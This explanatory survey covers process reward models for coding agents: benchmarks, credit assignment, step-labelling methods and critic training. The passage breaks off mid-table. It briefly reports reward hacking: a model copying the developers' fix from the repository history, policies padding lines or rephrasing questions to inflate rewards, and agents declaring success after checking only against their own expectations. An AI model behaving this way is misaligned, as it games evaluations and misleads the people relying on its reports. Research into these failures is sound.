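# Process reward models for LLM coding agents: what step-level rewards are meant to capture and how they are trained

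## Coding agents and what a score for a single step could mean

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository, the files that make up a program, by taking actions and reading their results. It searches the code, opens and edits files, runs programs and finally submits its changes. A process reward model is a second model that scores these actions one at a time. People build such models because coding agents are usually judged by whether a set of tests passes, and that result is available only after the attempt ends, which can take a hundred actions or more. A score for each action could steer the agent while it is still working, or let a training procedure make useful actions more likely and the rest less likely. It is hard to decide what the score should measure, though, because halfway through a repair the deciding tests have not yet run, and it is far from obvious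 what makes the latest action good.

### The agent loop

Most of the research takes its tasks from GitHub issues, which are bug reports and feature requests filed by users. The agent receives the text of one issue and a copy of the repository inside a container, where it can run commands without affecting the rest of the machine. In each step, the model writes some reasoning and one action, and the software around it (the scaffold or harness) executes the action and adds the output to the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes again. The steps repeat until the agent submits its work or hits a limit, and the whole sequence is called a trajectory.

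Scaffolds differ mainly in the actions they offer the agent. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent five tools: search, read a file, edit a file, run a shell command, and submit. Nearly all entries on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard come from a scaffold whose only tool is the bash command line, so the model has to search and edit files with shell commands. Attempts are long with either kind of scaffold. One training run by Cui and colleagues averaged about 47 turns per attempt (455,362 turns over 9,600 attempts), and their agents averaged between 78 and 121 turns on harder test tasks. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged over nine minutes and about 1.09 million tokens (word fragments) per task.

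*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) models the agent's loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The environment's true state includes every file and running process, and the agent never sees all of it. Its policy, the model that picks actions, chooses each one based on the history of the agent's previous actions and their outputs. The difference between state and history matters because reading a file adds to the history without changing the repository, while an edit changes the repository but may not show the agent what it broke.

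### Which tests decide, and where models stand

Each benchmark task comes from an issue that the project's developers have already fixed. The benchmark's builders restore the repository to its state just before that fix (the gold patch) and give the agent the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests that the agent never sees. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and catch damage to unrelated features. The agent can still run any tests already in the repository. It solves the task only if its final code passes every test in both sets, with no partial credit. It can fail in many ways because pass-to-pass tests typically outnumber fail-to-pass tests by ten to one or even a hundred to one, as Cui and colleagues note.

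The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its issues from 12 Python repositories, but many of the issues were vague or had tests that rejected good fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, with tasks that can take a professional hours or days and often touch several files. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. To make it less likely that models had trained on the answers, Scale AI chose code under strict copyleft licences and private code from startups.

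Frontier models now solve nearly all of Verified. Vals AI, which no longer runs the benchmark on new models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on September 1, 2026. Cui and colleagues list the same model at 96.0% on Verified and 79.2% on Pro. Scores on Pro are also rising quickly. The best models scored around 23% on its public tasks at launch, and OpenAI reported a rise to 80.3% within eight months. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, lists Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at 89.9% in figures it keeps up to date. The top score on Scale AI's own leaderboard is 61.5%, but that leaderboard uses Scale's choice of scaffold and omits Opus 5.5 and most of the other recent flagships.

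These models still often fail at longer work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives an agent a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, each starting from the code the agent left after the previous request. Claude Opus 5.5 completes the whole chain in only 18.5% of attempts. Agents that failed had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. That benchmark uses "step" for an entire request worth hours of work, but here the word always means one action of the agent.

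Passing a benchmark's hidden tests is not always a reliable sign of a correct fix. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found that 59.4% had tests or descriptions so flawed that even a very capable solver would struggle. In one task, from the Python checker pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name, so a good fix that uses a different one fails. The audit implies about 82 flawed tasks out of 500. Claude Opus 5 fails only 15 of the 500, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82. Skill at repair is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Memorization may also contribute, since OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce gold patches or problem details for some tasks from memory. According to the coding-tool vendor Verdent, OpenAI judged roughly 30% of the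 public Pro tasks broken in July 2026 and withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark. Flawed tests also produce wrong step labels when those labels come from the final test result. If an agent writes a sound fix for the pylint task but gives the function another name, all of its steps are labeled as failures.

Most experiments with step rewards use much weaker models than those at the top of these tables. Zainullina and colleagues started from a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 16.2% of a 50-task sample of Verified in a single run. Cui and colleagues (2026) used a base model that solves 53.6% of Verified and 30.8% of Pro. Weak agents make many mistakes that a step score could help correct. These experiments don't show whether the same score would help an agent that already solves 97% of Verified, which would leave only 15 unsolved tasks to test it on.

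### One reward for a whole trajectory

The test result at the end is an outcome reward, which is 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise. Working out which earlier steps deserve credit or blame for that result is the credit assignment problem, an old problem in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A successful trajectory can include pointless searches and edits that the agent later had to undo, while a failed one can include a correct diagnosis.

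A common training rule makes the difficulty concrete. The agent attempts the same task K times, and attempt k receives

A_k = R_k − (average of R over the other K − 1 attempts),

where R is the outcome reward. Say there are four attempts and one succeeds. The success gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Every step in an attempt then inherits that attempt's number. If one of the failures found the right file in two steps and spoiled things with a careless edit at step 40, training pushes down the search, the reading and the careless edit all with the same force.

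Training on outcomes alone still works, because over enough attempts good searches appear more often in successes than in failures, and the errors in crediting individual steps partly cancel. Using only outcome rewards with GRPO, a method that also compares attempts at the same task, Cui and colleagues raised their base model's score on Verified from 53.6% to 58.2%. The average number of turns also rose, from 79.6 to 113.5. Some of the extra turns may have been useful checks, but a reward given only at the end provides no direct way to tell those from padding, and each additional attempt that might settle the question requires another long run in a container.

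### Choosing an action and training the agent

One of the two main uses of step scores is to choose among actions during a run. In what Zainullina and colleagues call 1-step lookahead, the policy proposes K candidate actions, a critic (a learned model that estimates how well an attempt will turn out) scores each, and the scaffold executes only the highest-scoring one. The critic must therefore score each action before its output is available.

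Trying all K actions and keeping the one that works is difficult because the container is hard to return to an earlier state. Zainullina and colleagues point out that software for saving and restoring a running container does not reliably preserve shared memory or the background processes that an agent starts. Replaying all earlier actions in a fresh container is slow and may not reproduce the same state, since timing and other chance factors differ from run to run. Lookahead avoids this problem. It requires the model to write K actions instead of one, but the added cost is modest because most of the cost of a long run comes from the text that the model reads.

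The other use of step scores is in training, where they supplement or replace the outcome reward so that steps in the same trajectory can be reinforced or discouraged separately. The trajectory is usually complete before scoring begins, so the scorer can see each action's output and what happened afterwards. The size of the score matters more in training than in lookahead, which only needs to rank a few candidates at one moment. Training scales its updates by the scores, so scores that are systematically too high for late steps, for example, will distort the policy even if they rank the candidates perfectly at every step.

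Researchers often distinguish outcome reward models, which score finished attempts and are naturally suited to picking the best of several, from process reward models, which score steps or partial trajectories. The distinction is blurry in practice, because a critic that estimates future success can also score the final action, when the only thing left to predict is whether the tests pass. Zainullina and colleagues use one critic in both roles.

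### Four things the number could mean

A high score could simply mean that a step is correct. This definition suits mathematics, where a line of a derivation either follows from the previous ones or does not, better than it suits repository work. Opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant is a normal part of looking for a bug, and few programmers would call it an error. Mistakes also don't usually determine the outcome. Zainullina and colleagues observe that an agent which gets 80% of its decisions right, and cannot repair the others, completes T steps without a fault with probability 0.8^T. For a trajectory of 47 steps, that is about three in 100,000. Agents succeed far more often than this, so many of their poor steps must be either harmless or repairable, and labeling such a step "wrong" does little to predict whether the attempt will succeed.

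A score can instead estimate where the attempt is heading. The return from a step is the sum of the later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With a single reward r at the end this comes to

R_t = γ^(T−t−1) · r,

where T is the number of steps and t counts them from 0. A γ below 1 makes the return smaller the further a step lies from the end, a device that some step labels of 2025 depend on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With γ = 1, it is simply the probability that the attempt will pass its tests.

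Action value depends on the particular agent, however. An edit that leaves a small bug behind has a high action value if the agent usually tests its work and a low one if it tends to submit straight away. Action value also gives full credit for any way of passing the tests, including copying the solution. The containers for SWE-bench Pro included the repository's full version history, and Morph reports that a user of one popular scaffold found Claude Opus 4.6 retrieving the developers' own fix from that history in 21% of 100 tasks. Before the scaffold's maintainers blocked this in March 2026, the search that found the fix would have had a very high action value.

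Advantage corrects for how promising the situation already was. Write V(s) for the average action value in state s, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. Then

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what this agent would do on average at this point. For choosing among candidates in one state it makes no difference which of the two a critic estimates, because V(s) is the same for all of them and drops out of any comparison:

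A(s, a₁) − A(s, a₂) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂).

Action value and advantage can rank actions differently when the actions are taken in different states. A mediocre action on a nearly finished repair can have an action value of 0.90, while an excellent one on a task that looked lost has only 0.35. If the average action would have given 0.92 in the first state and 0.10 in the second, the advantages are −0.02 and +0.25. A training rule that rewards raw action value would favour the mediocre action, mostly because the repair was already nearly finished.

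Finally, a score can record directly observable progress. Designers choose a quantity that describes how far along the repository or the agent's search is, and score each step by how much that quantity changes. Cui and colleagues, for instance, run the hidden tests during the attempt and count how many now pass. Such a measure needs no learned model and does not depend on how the agent will behave later, but it covers only what its designers decided to count.

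### A repair in seven steps

An invented example shows how much these meanings can differ. An agent has to fix a bug in one file, and grading uses 4 fail-to-pass tests and 50 pass-to-pass tests. The table gives the chance of success after each step. This is the share of runs that would end with all 54 tests passing if the same agent continued a thousand times from that step, with the repository and the agent's context restored exactly each time.

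| Step | What the agent does | Fail-to-pass tests passing | Pass-to-pass tests broken | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 of 4 | 0 of 50 | 0.40 | |
| 1 | Runs a search that lists the relevant file | 0 of 4 | 0 of 50 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 2 | Opens an irrelevant file | 0 of 4 | 0 of 50 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| 3 | Opens the relevant file | 0 of 4 | 0 of 50 | 0.60 | +0.17 |
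| 4 | Makes a first edit | 3 of 4 | 1 of 50 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 5 | Runs the repository's tests | 3 of 4 | 1 of 50 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 6 | Makes a second edit | 4 of 4 | 0 of 50 | 0.97 | +0.22 |
| 7 | Submits | 4 of 4 | 0 of 50 | 1.00 | +0.03 |

If γ = 1 and each action has only one possible output, a step's action value is the chance of success after it, and its advantage is how much the step changed that chance. If outputs vary, as with a test that fails at random, the change equals the advantage only on average over the possible outputs. The 0.03 missing from the chance of success before step 7 is the chance that this agent would have kept editing its finished repair and broken it.

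The outcome reward gives all seven steps a 1, including the wasted look at step 2. The changes add up to 0.60, the distance from 0.40 to 1, but are spread very unevenly across the steps. If the agent instead submitted right after step 4, one of the 50 tests would still be broken and one of the 4 would still fail, so the outcome reward would be 0 for the entire attempt. The changes for steps 1 to 4 would stay the same, and the decision to submit would receive the full drop from 0.70 to 0, which is the kind of division credit assignment is meant to produce.

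Step 2 also shows that action value and advantage rank actions from the same state in the same order. Suppose the agent had considered opening the relevant file at once, with an action value of 0.62, compared with 0.43 for the irrelevant file. Since V = 0.45, the advantages are +0.17 and −0.02, so the gap is 0.19 on both measures. Steps 3 and 5 start from different states, and the two measures rank them in opposite orders. Running the tests has the higher action value (0.75 against 0.60), but opening the right file has the higher advantage (+0.17 against +0.05).

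The count of fixed tests stays flat for the first three steps, rises by three quarters of its total at step 4, stays flat while the agent runs the tests, and gains the last quarter at step 6. Measured by chance of success, though, the second edit is worth more than twice as much as the first (+0.22 against +0.10), because the attempt earns nothing until the last failing test and the broken one both pass. The three steps of searching and reading, which together raised the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.60, get no credit when only fixed tests are counted. A measure that also counted relevant files in view would credit steps 1 and 3, but still not step 5, where the only change was that the agent could now see the broken test.

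Step 4 is neither clearly correct nor clearly incorrect, because it fixes most of the bug but damages something else. Reviewers would disagree about whether to accept it as a first draft or send it back.

The same steps would get different scores with a different agent. An agent that always runs the tests after an edit might already have a 0.90 chance of success after step 4, so step 5 would add almost nothing. A model that solves 97% of such tasks starts at 0.97 on average, so the steps of a successful attempt together add only 0.03. A critic would have to be very precise to identify the good steps from such small differences.

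In practice, nobody has the thousand continuations. Producing them would require repeatedly restoring a container from the middle of a run, which containers do badly, and running a full attempt each time. Anyone who wants a number for step 3 has to get it from a method that needs less computation.

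## Step-by-step feedback before repository agents, 2022 to early 2025

Step-level reward models come from work on mathematics, where a solution is a short text, each line is a step, and a program can check the final answer. Researchers could pay people to grade every line, and later they had a language model finish a solution many times from any line they chose. Most attempts to score a coding agent's steps start from one of these two methods.

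### People grading lines of mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first broad comparison between grading the steps and grading the answer. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained two reward models to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each line of a solution. The labels for the outcome-trained model depended only on whether the final answer was right, so every line of a solution had the same label. For the process-trained model, people labeled each line by whether all the lines so far were right. These annotators compared each solution with a reference and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a line that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer.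 Lines before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

Grading individual steps made little difference to accuracy. The language model generated 96 solutions per problem, and their answers were put to a vote weighted by a reward model's scores. The winning answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the outcome-trained reward model and 14.1% with the process-trained one. The outcome-trained model had apparently learned to grade steps without step labels. Its line-by-line predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad line is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

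Models sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When a model was trained only on whether its final answers were right, without a reward model, 19.8% of its solutions that reached the right answer contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. One of its solutions got the correct number of face masks from the premise that "there are 2 days in a day".

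*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with GPT-4, harder problems and about eighty times as many labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, holds roughly 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one line in each. In a smaller experiment, random selection needed about 2.6 times as many labels to achieve the same performance. Annotators again stopped at the first mistake. A solution's score was the product of the probabilities that each line was correct.

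Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process-trained model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process-trained model in place of human annotators. Step labels produced better reward models than outcome labels at every dataset size. These results may also explain the near-tie in the DeepMind experiment, since a small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

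The annotators' instructions for PRM800K also contained an early attempt to separate progress from correctness. Annotators labeled a line positive only if it was correct and moved the solution forward, and neutral if it was correct but led nowhere. In the first phase of the project, they graded several alternative next lines at each point, and the solution continued from a randomly selected positive line, or from a neutral one if none was positive. These solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral lines that were reasonable but barely approached an answer. Yet the best-performing way of scoring solutions treated neutral lines as positive, so checking for errors was apparently enough for choosing among finished solutions.

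### Counting how often a line leads to the answer

Human grading was too expensive to repeat for every new model and subject. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with sampling. They cut a solution off after a given line, had a language model (the completer) finish it N times, and counted how many of the finished solutions reached the known answer. The soft label is the share that succeeded, and the hard label is 1 if any succeeded:

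y_soft = (number of correct completions) / N

y_hard = 1 if at least one completion is correct, otherwise 0.

Take an invented four-line solution and N = 8, the number that Wang and colleagues used.

| Solution cut off after | Correct completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1, a sensible start | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Line 2, a useful equation | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Line 3, an arithmetic slip | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
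| Line 4, which builds on the slip | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

One of the eight completions noticed the slip in line 3 and corrected it, so the hard label marks the error a line late. This is not a rare accident. If a line leaves only a 5% chance of success, at least one of eight completions will still succeed with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The soft label is more informative, but Wang and colleagues chose the hard one because a language model can learn it as an ordinary next-word prediction, with one special token for "has potential" and another for "no potential". The loss for each line is the cross-entropy

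−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)],

where r is the predicted probability that the label is 1.

They labeled about 440,000 solutions in this way, using a 7-billion-parameter completer. On 500 MATH problems with 256 candidate solutions each, the resulting reward model raised the accuracy of a LLaMA2-70B solver to 44.5%, compared with 40.4% for an outcome-trained reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. The gain over the outcome-trained model was smaller with a DeepSeek 67B solver, at 47.0% compared with 45.3%. When used for training, step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while outcome rewards raised it to 31.3%.

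Annotators judged whether a line was right, whereas sampling counts how many completions from that line succeed. This count estimates the line's action value, meaning how likely a particular model, the completer, is to solve the problem from there. An ingenious line can get a 0 if the completer cannot build on it, and a useless line gets a high score if the completer would have solved the problem regardless of that line. The method spread anyway because it was cheap. *LeanPRM* (2026) still lists human annotators and sampled continuations as the main sources of step labels, and adds a third for mathematical proofs, the proof checker Lean.

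### Rewarding the change in the odds

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that a step's reward should be its advantage rather than its action value. They compute the advantage for a second policy, the prover μ:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s).

The reward is therefore how much line a changes the prover's chance of finishing the solution correctly. The paper's example uses beam search, which extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps only the best few at each stage. Ranking by action value kept a line that lowered a promising partial solution's chance of success by 0.05, and discarded a line that raised a poor one's chance by 0.20.

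Setlur and colleagues compute the new reward with a second policy, the prover, because using the policy in training would not change the direction of its updates. They add the new reward to the usual one, so each step receives Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a), where π is the policy in training, μ is the prover, and α sets the weight of the new reward. Subtracting π's average V^π(s), which does not change the expected update, leaves A^π + αA^μ. If the prover is π itself, this is (1 + α)A^π, which only makes the updates larger.

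The prover should be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any line and a very weak one from almost none, so in both cases the change in its chance of success is close to zero. One way to get a prover of suitable strength is to let the policy try K times and keep a correct answer if there is one, which turns a success chance of Q into 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose a good line raises the policy's own chance from 0.10 to 0.20. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the reward for that line is 0.25 instead of 0.10. With K = 32, it rises from 0.966 to 0.999, and the reward is only 0.03. K = 4 worked best in the paper's search experiments. The prover can also be weaker than the policy. A 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for training both a 2-billion and a 9-billion-parameter policy, although both policies soon overtook it.

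On MATH, with Google's Gemma models, search guided by these rewards was more than 8% more accurate than picking among finished solutions with an outcome-trained model. In reinforcement learning, the accuracy gain was over 6%, and training needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier automatic step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a policy for a strong prover's chance of success after each step (its action value), rather than for the change in that chance, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a restatement, so every restatement scored well.

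Changes in the chance of success are harder to estimate than its level, which is a drawback of using them as rewards. Step 3 of the seven-step repair described earlier raised the chance of success from 0.43 to 0.60. With eight continuations before the step and eight after it, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.25, larger than the 0.17 change. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take nearly 200 continuations at each point. A trained reward model can average out some of the noise, but it has to learn from a great many solutions to do so.

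### Lines of code, repositories and a simulated household

In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) extend sampled labels to short programs, treating each line of code as a step. A partial program counts as correct if any of 20 completions passes all the unit tests. They use binary search to avoid checking every line. In a five-line program, they first try to complete the first three lines. If a completion passes, they try the first four. If no completion of those four passes, lines 1 to 3 get +1 and lines 4 and 5 get −1. They train the reward model to predict these labels with a squared-error loss.

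In reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit the line scores. It could collect more reward by writing more lines, so Dai and colleagues divided each reward by the number of lines. It could also write comments, which are easier to get right than code, so the researchers labeled comments 0.

Dai and colleagues raised the score of ByteDance's Doubao-Lite from 28.2% to 29.8% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of 612 programming problems, by using the reward model both for line rewards and as the starting point for the training algorithm's estimate of future reward. The first version of the paper also reported a rise from 31.8% to 35.8% on an internal benchmark, which a later version omits. The LiveCodeBench gain depended heavily on the reward model's training data. The score was 26.9%, lower than without any step rewards, when the reward model learned from all the labeled programs, and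 reached 29.8% only when it learned just from failed programs with a salvageable beginning. Dai and colleagues compared these choices on LiveCodeBench itself, so part of the 1.6-point gain may come from picking the best of several variants. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 27.5% to 30.1%, which is some evidence that the method helps.

Step scores reached whole repositories at about the same time, but with no training behind them. In *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024), a prompted language model called the Value Agent reads the trajectory so far and writes a score and an explanation. The scores guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of alternative trajectories and repeatedly decides which one to extend. It chooses the action with the highest value of

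V(s, a) + C√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + αe^(−β(d−1)) − γ√d,

where V is the Value Agent's score, N counts visits, d is the depth in the tree, and the remaining letters are fixed constants (γ is not a discount factor here). The square root with C favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and the last two terms favour branching early. The search returns to earlier points through a git-like tree of repository versions. When it reopens an earlier point, the agent also receives the Value Agent's written criticism of what it did there before.

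On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, the search improved the results of five models by an average of 23% relative to their baselines. GPT-4o went from solving 25.7% of tasks to 31.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores, because the search could also run for up to 100 iterations, supplied written feedback and ended with a debate between models over the candidate patches. When the search had found a correct patch, the scores alone selected one 73% of the time, while the debate did so 84% of the time.

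The Value Agent gave low scores to actions that correctly looked for more context, even when they found the right file. It rated successful searches as valuable only after Antoniades and colleagues wrote separate instructions for judging searches, plans and edits.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a scorer for agents from rollouts, meaning complete runs of the current policy. The test was ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, in at most 30 actions. The method, AgentPRM, never restarts a game from the middle. It plays many games from the beginning, groups all the runs that passed through the same history and took the same action, and averages their discounted returns:

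Q̂(s, a) = average of R_t over all runs that took action a after history s.

Suppose three runs share an action and γ = 0.9. If one run succeeds after a delay of four steps, another succeeds after nine, and the third fails, the label is (0.9⁴ + 0.9⁹ + 0)/3, or about 0.35. The reward model learns these labels with Math-Shepherd's cross-entropy loss, except that the label y can now be a fraction. The policy then trains to choose higher-scoring actions while staying close to its previous version, and the cycle repeats with new games.

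Over three rounds of 10,000 games each, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 64.9% to 88.1% on unfamiliar games. It reached 91.0% when the reward model could choose among 16 proposed actions at every turn. GPT-4o, working from a prompt alone, managed 65.7%. One longer training run showed the limits of a learned score: success fell from 82% to 70% while the reward model's scores kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect the problem with several reward models trained on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together. *VeriGate* (2026) still considers it problematic to rely on such models for the main reward in training, for the same reason. (*AgentPRM* (2025), a later paper by other authors, uses the name for a different scorer, which combines the chance of reaching the goal with the dependence between successive steps.)

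### What did not carry over to repositories

The PRM800K annotators judged whether each step was correct, but that question doesn't fit much of what a coding agent does, because an action such as reading a file is neither true nor false. Someone grading a search through a repository has to judge whether it was a reasonable thing to try, given what the agent knew at the time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also says that the correctness of an agent's action is not clear-cut and that researchers must estimate it from eventual outcomes. In September 2026, *PRO-Step* (2026) found that step-reward research was still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct.

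The rule of stopping at the first mistake is also less useful for coding agents. An error in a proof or a finished program stays there and affects everything after it, but an agent can undo a bad edit in its next action. Nearly every point before submission could therefore still lead to a correct patch, and a binary search for the first fatal step would often find nothing until the agent submits. Multiplying step probabilities is even less suitable, because it lowers the score for every error, including those the agent has repaired.

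Sampled continuations avoid the question of correctness, but they take a lot of computation in a repository. Attempts in the training run by Cui and colleagues averaged about 47 steps. For an attempt of that length, sampling eight continuations from each of the 46 unfinished points would add 8,648 steps if each continuation ended at step 47, as many steps as 184 more attempts. Many of these steps would run programs or tests. Each continuation would also have to start from a faithful copy of the container, which is hard to obtain in the middle of a run.

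Choudhury's way around restarting depends on different runs passing through the same history. This overlap was limited even in the household game, where Choudhury had far fewer usable states when trying to train on comparisons between actions from the same state. In a repository, the agent writes its own reasoning and commands, and a single different word makes two histories distinct. Almost every group then contains one run, and the average is just that run's discounted result.

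## Turning a test result into a score for every step, spring 2025

Choudhury's averages can only be computed from runs that share a history, so two teams building critics for coding agents settled for a cruder label in spring 2025. They calculated a number for every step of an attempt from that attempt's own test result, trained a large language model to predict these numbers, and relied on the model to average over similar rather than identical situations.

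In April 2025, Xingyao Wang's post *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* described a critic built from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder for the open-source coding agent OpenHands. A month later, Zainullina and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius described one built from Llama 3.1 70B. They had tried a different method in 2024, which Nebius' *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents* describes.

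### From the next word to a single number

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and its layers revise that vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, an ordinary model multiplies the vector by a large matrix, the unembedding layer, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores determine which word is likely to come next. Zainullina and colleagues removed this matrix and put in its place a linear layer with a single output. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, who train agents for games and simulated shopping, write out the formula for such a layer:

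V = w · h + b,

where h is the vector at the chosen position, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. This small layer, the scalar head or regression head, starts with no knowledge of code. The vector h, however, comes from a model that has read a great deal of it, and training adjusts the layers that produce h as well as the head.

The head could produce a number at every token, so the designers have to choose where to read it. Zainullina and colleagues add a special token at the end of every agent turn, after the reasoning and the command but before the command's output, and use the number at that token as the critic's estimate of the action value. They mask the loss at every other token, so each turn counts once in training, however long it is. In the OpenHands post, the regression head sits on top of the last layer and learns one target per action, but the post doesn't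 specify the token at which the head is read.

Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the vector at the end of turn 12 can depend only on the text up to that point. One pass over a finished 47-step attempt therefore yields 47 predictions, each made without the output of the action it scores. Lookahead also requires scoring actions without their output. The meaning of a prediction depends on the position where it is read. Chen and colleagues read their turn-level value just before the agent writes its response, which gives V(s) rather than the action value Q(s, a). The 2024 Nebius critic predicted both, so it could also supply advantages.

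Zainullina and colleagues trained all of the critic's weights except the embedding layer, the table that gives each token its starting vector. The special token's starting vector therefore stayed fixed, and the layers above it had to learn to gather the relevant information at that position. Training this many weights takes a lot of compute. LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, came into use for step scores later. The team made 459 updates over four epochs, using batches of 128. That comes to about 14,700 sequences per epoch, far fewer than their 80,000 trajectories, so either several trajectories shared a sequence or some were never used in training.

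A critic may not need so large a model. Chen and colleagues built one from only the first two of a model's 28 layers, and their agents did better at household and shopping tasks with it than with the full-depth critic. But in Nebius's coding tests, critics with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave less useful guidance than the one with 70 billion. Judging a code edit probably takes more understanding of the text than judging a household action such as opening a cupboard.

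*Turn-PPO* (2025) still uses the same basic construction, attaching a value head to a pretrained model and fitting it to the discounted return from each turn onward.

### What the critic has to read

The critic needs to see earlier steps because the same command can be good or bad depending on what came before it. Running `submit` is a good action when the agent has fixed the bug and seen the tests pass, and a bad one when the last edit broke something. To tell these cases apart, the critic needs the test output from two steps earlier, the edit before that, and the original issue, in case the agent has fixed the wrong problem. Similarly, opening a file may reveal something useful at step 3 but be a sign at step 30 that the agent is repeating itself. A scorer that saw only the latest command could learn which commands are common in successful attempts, but very little about whether the command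 came at the right time.

Zainullina and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. Over 47 steps, that is about 700 tokens per step for the reasoning, command and output together, and one long test log can use as many tokens as several average steps. Attempts longer than the limit must be truncated. Cutting the beginning would remove the issue, while cutting the end would remove the last edits and the submission, which are the best evidence of how the attempt turned out.

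The limit can also affect what the critic learns from attempts that do fit. Nebius's agent stopped when it ran out of context, and the tests ran on whatever changes it had made by then. Zainullina and colleagues observed that running out of context often coincided with a mistake the agent could not undo. A critic trained on such attempts may learn to treat a nearly full context as a bad sign, which would be misleading for an agent with a larger context window.

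Attempts at newer tasks are too long for this window. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, cite a benchmark whose attempts take 53 to 532 turns and contain millions of tokens on average. A 32,768-token critic could process only about 3% of a million-token attempt. Hu and Chong discarded 16% of the data for their own verifier because the attempts exceeded 64,000 tokens or contained no submitted patch. OpenHands also trained a later critic with a 64,000-token limit, though that model accepts up to 256,000.

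### Labels from the final test

Both teams start from the discounted return defined earlier, which OpenHands writes as a rule that runs backwards from the final test result:

r_t = γ r_{t+1}, with γ = 0.99.

Every step of a failed attempt gets 0. In the successful seven-step repair, the labels come out as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | Steps remaining | Label | Chance of success afterwards |
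|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs a search that lists the relevant file | 6 | 0.941 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Opens an irrelevant file | 5 | 0.951 | 0.43 |
| 3 | Opens the relevant file | 4 | 0.961 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Makes a first edit | 3 | 0.970 | 0.70 |
| 5 | Runs the repository's tests | 2 | 0.980 | 0.75 |
| 6 | Makes a second edit | 1 | 0.990 | 0.97 |
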